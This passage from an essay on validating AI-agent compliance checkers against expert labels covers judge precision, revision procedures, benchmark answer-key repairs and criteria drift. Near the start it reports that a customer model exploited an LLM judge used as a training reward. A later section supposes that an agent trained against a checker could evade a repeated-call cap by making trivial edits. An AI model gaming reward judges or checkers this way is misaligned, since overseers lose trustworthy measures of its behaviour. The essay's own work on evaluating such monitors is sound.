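The judge's precision was 65% on upgrades, 18% on internal pricing, 12% on return flights and 0% on the confirmation rule. The agent rarely changed anything, making only nine bookings or reservations in 50 conversations with one of the trained customers. The confirmation rule therefore seldom applied, and most of the judge's flags for it must have come when there was nothing to confirm.

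The judge's verdicts also served as a reward in training, and one version of the customer model learned to exploit them. The judge's count of confirmation violations rose from 133 to 302 during training. Mishra and colleagues also had a formal check for this rule, which flags any change made without an earlier explicit confirmation, and it flagged none of these violations. If a company had used this judge to validate the check, the check would have appeared to miss all of them.

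These results apply to one judge and four rules, two of which concern things the agent should have brought up. The people who built the system also labelled the instances. Other judges can do better or just as badly. The panel of three models described earlier matched people well on one benchmark but did little better than chance on another, so a company can't know in advance how well its own judge will match people.

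The study also weakens the argument that expert verdicts cost too much. Two people discovered with 208 labels that the judge was unusable for these rules, and far fewer would have been enough. With a better judge, a company could use prediction-powered inference to get more precise estimates from a small number of expert labels.

### Errors that only real trajectories reveal

The errors in the shop's encoding show what each substitute can detect. The table leaves out the language-model judge, which could in principle catch all of them but has an unknown error rate until someone compares its verdicts with those of experts.

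| Error | Two formal versions | Generated tests | Reading the encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule requires the agent to list the details | Found if only one version omits it | Found if a test leaves out the details | Usually found |
| A yes to one change covers another | Found if the versions differ | Found if someone thinks of the case | Found if the prose is literal enough |
| The log omits the price | Not found | Not found if the test logs are complete | Not found unless the reader checks real logs |
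| The event mapping doesn't recognise "go for it" | Not found | Found if a test uses the phrase | Not found unless the reader thinks of the phrase |

The substitutes are most useful for the first two errors, which are mismatches between the policy and the formula. The other two depend on what the shop's software records and how its customers write, which nobody can learn from the policy. Agents also do things no one planned for, and Wu and Gong's checker did much worse on violations its designers hadn't anticipated.

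Two formal versions of the policy may give different answers on whether a customer's waiver, "don't ask me", counts as consent. That would be a good reason to consult the policy's owner. But if all versions give the same answer, their agreement doesn't show what the shop wants.

The substitutes also don't measure how often an error occurs. A solver finds the price switch whether the agent makes one every day or never, and a failed test counts once however many customers the error affects. To estimate the 30 missed violations per 1,000 trajectories, the shop needs a random sample of its agent's trajectories and people who can say which ones broke the policy. It still makes sense to run the other checks first, so that experts can look for errors nobody has thought of instead of spending their hours on a missing rule or a program that rejects everything.

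## Revising an encoding from its disagreements with experts

The checker's verdicts differ from those of the shop's experts on 60 runs. Half are false violations and half are missed violations. The formula isn't always at fault, and even if it is edited until the checker matches the experts on every labelled run, the checker can still be wrong about new runs.

### A revision procedure

Before anyone edits anything, the shop should divide its labelled trajectories at random into a working set, which the encoder may study, and a held-out sample, which the encoder doesn't see. The revision then has five steps:

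1. Group the disagreements by rule, and within each rule by what happened. Twenty flagged waivers are one problem, not twenty.
2. Find the fault behind each group.
3. Make the smallest edit that corrects it.
4. Rerun the checker on the whole working set, including the runs it already judged correctly, and look at every verdict that changed.
5. Once the edits are finished, measure precision and recall on the held-out sample.

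If the encoder studies the formula's errors on the held-out sample and edits the formula again, those runs become part of the working set, and the next estimate needs newly labeled runs.

For the diagnosis, the shop has to consider its labels and its policy as well as the places where an encoding can lose meaning:

| Fault | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The experts reverse their verdict when they re-read the run | Correct the reference verdict |
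| Written policy | The text supports both verdicts | Ask the policy's owner, then rewrite the sentence |
| Log | The trajectory contains the deciding fact and the log doesn't | Record the fact |
| Event mapping | The log contains the fact, but a proposition has the wrong value | Change the mapping |
| Formula | Every proposition has the right value and the verdict is still wrong | Change or add a formula |

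It makes sense to check the experts' labels before revising the encoding, so that nobody rewrites a formula to match a mistaken label. The experts should re-read the disputed runs mixed with undisputed ones, without knowing which are which.

AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives similar advice for its service that checks chatbot answers. When a test fails, the developer has to find out whether the service translated the text into the wrong variables and values, or whether the rules are wrong. AWS recommends always checking the translation first. It says most faults are there but gives no figures.

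One of its examples shows why the order matters. A company grants parental leave after a year of employment, but the service misreads "2 years" as two months and rejects an employee who qualifies. A developer who looked only at the rule might lower the threshold to one month. The test would then pass, but the service would also wrongly approve a claim from someone three months into the job.

When the translation is right, the direction of the error helps locate the fault in the encoding. If the service approves a claim it should reject, AWS tells the developer to look for a missing rule, a missing variable or a rule that is too permissive. If it rejects a claim it should approve, a rule is too restrictive or misstates the source document. The service also lists the rules behind each verdict, which makes it easy to group disagreements by rule.

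AWS considers it less risky to change a variable's description than to change a rule. This may not hold for the shop, because several rules can use the same proposition. If the encoder changes the mapping so that "go for it" counts as a yes, every formula containing "confirm" may give different verdicts, including formulas that nobody was trying to fix.

The guide also lets developers change a test's expected result in some cases, such as when an answer leaves out conditions and the company finds that acceptable. That is reasonable for a test the developer invented, but the encoder shouldn't be able to overrule an expert's verdict to remove a disagreement.

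### The repeated-call rule

A rule from ClawsBench, the set of simulated office tasks, shows how difficult the diagnosis can be. *ClawsBench* (2026) prints the agent's policy in full, and the rule is headed "Do Not Get Stuck in Loops". The agent must change its approach if a request to a service returns the same results twice, and must stop and try a different strategy if it has made "more than 3 identical API calls". The benchmark's designers wrote the policy after studying one small model's failures in a pilot, so the rule is presumably meant to stop agents from repeating unproductive requests.

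Hua and colleagues encoded the second sentence as a cap. Let n(x, t) be the number of times the agent has sent the request x by position t in the log. The checker reports a violation if

n(x, t) > 3 for some x and t

The encoding flagged three runs that the three language models serving as labellers had passed. In all three, the agent repeated a read request, but in two it was also making changes, so it had some reason to look again. This suggests resetting the count of identical requests whenever the agent creates, edits or deletes something. The condition then becomes m(x, t) > 3, where m(x, t) is the number of identical requests since the last change.

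| What the agent did | Count every repeat | Reset after a change | Model labellers | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relisted email labels while creating labels and tagging messages | Flag | Probably pass | Compliant | Not reported |
| Reread a document several times around its one edit | Flag | Depends on when it reread | Compliant | Violation |
| Listed the same files four times with no change in between | Flag | Flag | Compliant | Not reported |

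The revised rule probably clears the agent that relisted labels, unless it read the list more than three times between two changes. It doesn't help with the files, because nothing changed to reset the count. For the document, the result depends on how many times the agent read it before and after the edit, which Hua and colleagues don't report. An agent that read it three times before and three times after would pass, but four reads before the edit would still be flagged.

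The document is also the only one of the three cases with a reported human verdict, which was that it is a violation. If the reset clears this run, the revised checker's result will match the models' label but not the human one. An encoder who had only the models' labels would record that the edit had corrected a false violation, when it had made the checker miss a real one. Since the models' labels barely matched human ones on this benchmark, it makes sense to get human verdicts on the other two runs before changing anything.

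The files may need a different repair, or none. Hua and colleagues say that four identical requests exceed the cap as written. But the sentence that sets the cap can also mean that the duty to stop begins once the agent has made more than three calls. On that reading, the fourth call triggers the duty and only a fifth would violate it. The rule's other sentence supports the stricter reading, since under it an agent that gets the same list twice should already have changed its approach. Editing the formula can't settle which sentence governs, so the policy's owner has to decide.

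### Edits that trade one error for another

The number of requests since the last change can't exceed the total number, so m(x, t) ≤ n(x, t). The original checker therefore also flags every run that the edited one flags. An edit like this can remove false violations and can make the checker miss real ones, but it can't catch any violation that the original checker missed.

A new miss could occur if an agent stuck on a failed search added a space to a draft after every third attempt, because the count would never reach four. An agent probably wouldn't do this by accident, but one trained against the checker might learn to.

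The shop faces the same trade when it decides that waivers count as consent. Accepting them in the formula removes 20 of the 30 false violations. But suppose four of the 70 violations that the checker catches are the $20 waivers described earlier, in which the agent exceeded the customer's limit. The edited checker passes them because the log omits the price:

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
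|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 70 | 66 |
| Missed violations | 30 | 34 |
| False violations | 30 | 10 |
| Precision | 70% | 87% |
| Recall | 70% | 66% |

By the earlier cost formula, the edit is an improvement when 20 > 4K, meaning that K, the relative harm of a missed violation, is below 5. K may be that low for an audit but not for training. The shop could avoid this trade-off with a larger but better edit that records prices and accepts a waiver only up to the customer's limit.

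Comparing the accuracy of two versions of a checker takes fewer labels than measuring the accuracy of either one. When both give the same verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so only the runs on which they disagree need labels. In the shop's next 1,000 runs, that might again be 24 runs. At ten minutes each, an expert could read them all in four hours and determine whether the edit corrected more verdicts than it made wrong. This doesn't show how accurate the new version is, because both versions could be wrong on runs where they agree.

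### Many formulas fit the same labels

A labelled run rules out only the formulas that give the wrong verdict on it. For the repeated-call rule, an encoder could reset the count after any change, reset it only when the requested data changes, or count only repeats that return the same result. All three versions pass an agent that creates a label, lists the labels, creates another and lists them again. They can differ if the agent instead tags messages between the two list calls, since that changes the mailbox but probably not the list of labels.

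AWS's guide unintentionally provides an example. The source document requires "12+ months" of service, which would normally include an employee with exactly 12, but the repaired rule grants leave only for more than 12 months. A test with an 18-month employee passes under either version, and only a test at exactly 12 months would distinguish them.

More random runs may not help much, because cases where two formulas give different results can be rare. It is better to construct such a case, or search the logs for one, and ask the experts about that case alone. One verdict on an agent that relists labels after tagging messages would be more useful to the encoder than verdicts on a hundred runs without a repeated request. The experts' verdicts on such cases belong in the working set, not in the estimate of the error rates, because the cases are not a random sample.

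An encoder can fit any set of expert labels perfectly by adding enough exceptions. A formula that allows seven requests for email labels, six for documents and four for files might classify all three ClawsBench runs as compliant, but nothing in the policy supports those numbers. A useful safeguard is to require a reason for every edit. The reason must cite the policy or a ruling by the policy's owner, and it must be one that someone could have given without seeing the disputed run.

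Even when each edit is well motivated, keeping whichever one scores best leads the encoder to overstate agreement with the experts. Suppose ten versions of a checker each agree with the experts on 80% of all runs but make different mistakes. On a working set of 50 runs, some will score above 80% and some below by chance. If their results are independent, the best of the ten will score about 88% on average. An encoder could honestly report that figure and still overstate agreement by about eight percentage points. The effect is usually smaller in practice because versions of the same formula give the same verdict on most runs, but it increases with more versions or a smaller working set.

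### Agreement across the versions of one verifier

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) documented such a process in unusual detail in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. Their verifier judges agents that operate websites. Language models write a list of criteria for each task and use screenshots to score the run against them, so the verifier isn't a formal encoding. But its developers revised it as a team would revise a formal encoding, by comparing its verdicts with human labels after every change.

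The verifier gives one verdict on outcome, whether the user's goal was achieved, and another on process, whether the agent acted well in the circumstances. An agent that finds the right product and then meets a login page it can't pass fails on outcome but can get full marks for process. Policy compliance is closer to process because it concerns what the agent did.

One expert made 32 versions in three weeks. Agreement with people on outcome rose from a kappa near zero to about 0.7, while agreement on process stayed lower throughout. The paper attributes roughly half of the gain on outcome to better criteria. Early versions included requirements that weren't in the task. For a task about finding a concert in Nashville and songs by its performers, the old criteria also required ticket information and web links, and the run failed with 5 out of 9. Under the new criteria, the same run passed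 with 5 out of 6. An encoder who adds a duty that the policy doesn't contain makes the same mistake.

The expert developed the verifier on 140 labelled runs, and Rosset and colleagues then tested it on 106 runs from a different benchmark, with outside annotators:

| | Development set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa for outcome | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Kappa for process | 0.59 | 0.43 |

Both figures fell, as one would expect if some of the agreement came from fitting the development set. But the tasks, annotators and base rate also changed. The published error rates imply that about 58% of runs succeeded in the development set and about 17% in the second set, and this difference affects kappa by itself. The drop is therefore consistent with overfitting but doesn't show how much of it there was.

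The kappa of 0.58 for outcome comes from labels the annotators gave after reading the verifier's verdict and reasons. When they first judged the same runs without seeing the verdict, kappa was only 0.39. If a failed run counts as a violation, the verifier's false-violation rate fell from 62% against the first labels to 35% against the later ones, although the verifier hadn't changed.

Annotators changed 34 outcome labels, 33 of them towards the verifier's judgment. Some of these changes were clearly right. One annotator had accepted the used Porsche that an agent chose as the cheapest meeting a set of conditions, then noticed, thanks to the verifier, that a cheaper one was visible on the page. But the annotators read an argument for only one side, which biases the later labels towards the verifier.

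Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. For process, this holds even on the labels annotators gave before they saw the verifier's output. For outcome, the annotators' agreement with each other on those earlier labels was 0.57, well above the verifier's 0.39.

The team also had a language-model agent, Claude Opus 4.6, continue from the expert's best version. It could keep an edit only if kappa for outcome rose and the verifier didn't pass more failed runs. Over 11 rounds, one of which only repeated the measurement, it kept four sets of edits and discarded six. It discarded two of the six because the share of failures that the verifier passed on process had risen to 5.88%, which matches two runs out of 34, so a single run can decide whether an edit is kept.

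The verifier's kappa also varied by chance, from 0.64 to 0.71 with identical instructions, because the underlying language model doesn't always give the same answer. The agent discarded one set of edits for lowering kappa, but restored them after it measured the unedited version again and found that the earlier score had been lucky. This problem also affects a checker that uses a language model to map events, though not one built entirely from code. The shop should run the unedited version several times before crediting an edit with a small improvement.

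The agent eventually beat the expert's best score, but it did so on the same 140 runs that had guided its edits, so new runs would be needed to tell how much of the improvement was real.

### Repairing or excluding faulty cases

When the label or the task is wrong, a team can correct it or drop the case. Two teams did this with the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every τ-Bench task and published corrected answer keys for 24 of the 50 airline tasks and 18 of the 115 shop tasks, under the name τ-Bench Verified. One of the original airline keys required the agent to give a customer a $150 certificate for a delay, although the policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. One of the original shop keys included exchanging a product for itself. Sixteen of the 42 corrected keys accept several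 sequences of actions instead of one. They also found that 31 airline tasks and 53 shop tasks gave the simulated customer too little information. For example, one instruction was to pay with "the credit card" when there were two on file.

The repairs changed the ranking of the three models they tested:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Repaired airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
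| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

After the repairs, GPT-5 went from last to first. Cuadron and colleagues had also built a safeguard that, among other things, asks the user to confirm each change to the database. It improved GPT-5's score by 17.3 percentage points on the original airline tasks but by only 3.1 on the repaired ones. Errors in the tasks can also make an edit to an encoding look better or worse than it is.

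Princeton's leaderboard for agents, HAL, excludes tasks with known faults from its main τ-bench airline results. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports results on all 50 tasks and notes that 24 have known faults. *τ-bench (airline, clean)* covers the remaining 26. The highest accuracy is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26. If both pages list the same 13 agents, their average accuracy was 62% on the tasks that Princeton kept and about 25% on those it removed. Faulty answer keys would produce such a gap, but the removed tasks may also have been harder.

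Repairing a task, unlike excluding it, requires someone to decide what the right answer was, and that decision can be contestable. For one task, Cuadron and colleagues restate the policy as telling the agent to upgrade a basic economy ticket before changing its flights. An answer key in the successor benchmark treated the same step as a failure when Claude Opus 4.5 used it.

The shop can't drop waivers, because customers will keep writing them. It can exclude a run whose record is damaged, as long as it reports how many it excluded. If the policy is unclear, the shop needs a ruling, which should go into the written policy so that the agent gets it too.

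### Experts who change their criteria

Such rulings often come partway through labelling, because people discover what they think a rule requires by applying it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. Their tool, EvalGen, helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The developer grades some outputs as good or bad, a language model proposes checks written as code or as instructions to another model, and the tool selects the checks that best match the grades.

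Nine practitioners tried the tool. They needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading led them to refine the criteria, and some changed grades they had already given. This happened even when they had graded some outputs before writing any criteria. Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully define their criteria before they have seen outputs. Nine people using one tool are weak evidence for such a general claim, and a returns policy a company has used for years is probably more settled than criteria someone has just invented. But the waiver shows that a case can arise even under an old policy that its author never considered.

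The tool also illustrates the problem of fitting, because it selects checks using the developer's grades and then reports how well the selected checks agree with those same grades. The reported figure measures agreement on the working set and is weak evidence of agreement on new outputs.

If the shop's experts first treat waivers as violations but start accepting them halfway through, their labels follow two different policies, and the checker can't agree with both. An encoder might look for some difference between the early and late waivers and write a formula based on it. To prevent this, the shop should store the date of each label and the reason for it. After a ruling, the experts should review every earlier run it could affect, including those where they agreed with the checker.

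If the experts revise their reading of a rule while labelling the held-out sample, they have to relabel the affected runs before anyone calculates an error rate. If the encoder then has to change the formula to match the new reading, the shop needs another held-out sample. The shop can use old runs to test whether a new encoding matches a new policy, but it would be unfair to hold the agent to a sentence that wasn't in its instructions at the time.

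Different groups of experts can be equally careful and still use different criteria. An annotator working with Rosset and colleagues re-read 30 runs from AgentRewardBench, the large set of labelled web tasks, that its experts had labelled successful, and judged eight to be failures. In one, the task was to open the item whose picture showed a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose a phone screenshot. Some of the eight disagreements may come from plain mistakes, but the annotator was also applying Rosset and colleagues' own guidelines for success. A checker tuned to one group's labels would look worse against the other's, even though the checker was just as good.

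### When to stop revising

The shop should decide what error rates it can accept before it starts, and stop once the held-out sample shows that it has reached them. If the target for recall is 80% and the estimate is 82% with an interval from 70% to 90%, the shop doesn't yet know whether it has met the target, and it needs more labels rather than another edit.

Some rules won't reach the target. One sign is that each new edit introduces about as many errors as it fixes, usually because the formula lacks a fact needed to distinguish the cases. If the log doesn't contain that fact, further edits will only replace some errors with others. Another sign is that the remaining disagreements resemble disagreements between two experts. The annotators in Rosset and colleagues' study reached a kappa of only 0.36 to 0.45 with each other on process. When people agree that little, an encoder who pushes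 the checker's agreement higher is likely to be fitting the habits of particular labellers, so the policy needs clearer wording before the encoding is revised further.

The checker can still help with a rule that is left to human review. The shop can use a deliberately broad formula to select runs for an expert to judge. For waivers, the checker could keep flagging every write without a confirmation, and staff could pass those in which the customer had clearly agreed in advance. The experts would still have to sample the runs that the checker doesn't select.

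For now, having a person review the runs that the repeated-call rule flags seems better than revising its formula. Hua and colleagues' cap flagged three of 60 runs that the models had labelled compliant. A person could read all three in half an hour, but three runs are far too few to choose between possible edits or to test the chosen one. If a later agent triggers the rule in hundreds of runs, reading them will take much longer, but there will also be enough cases to revise the formula properly.
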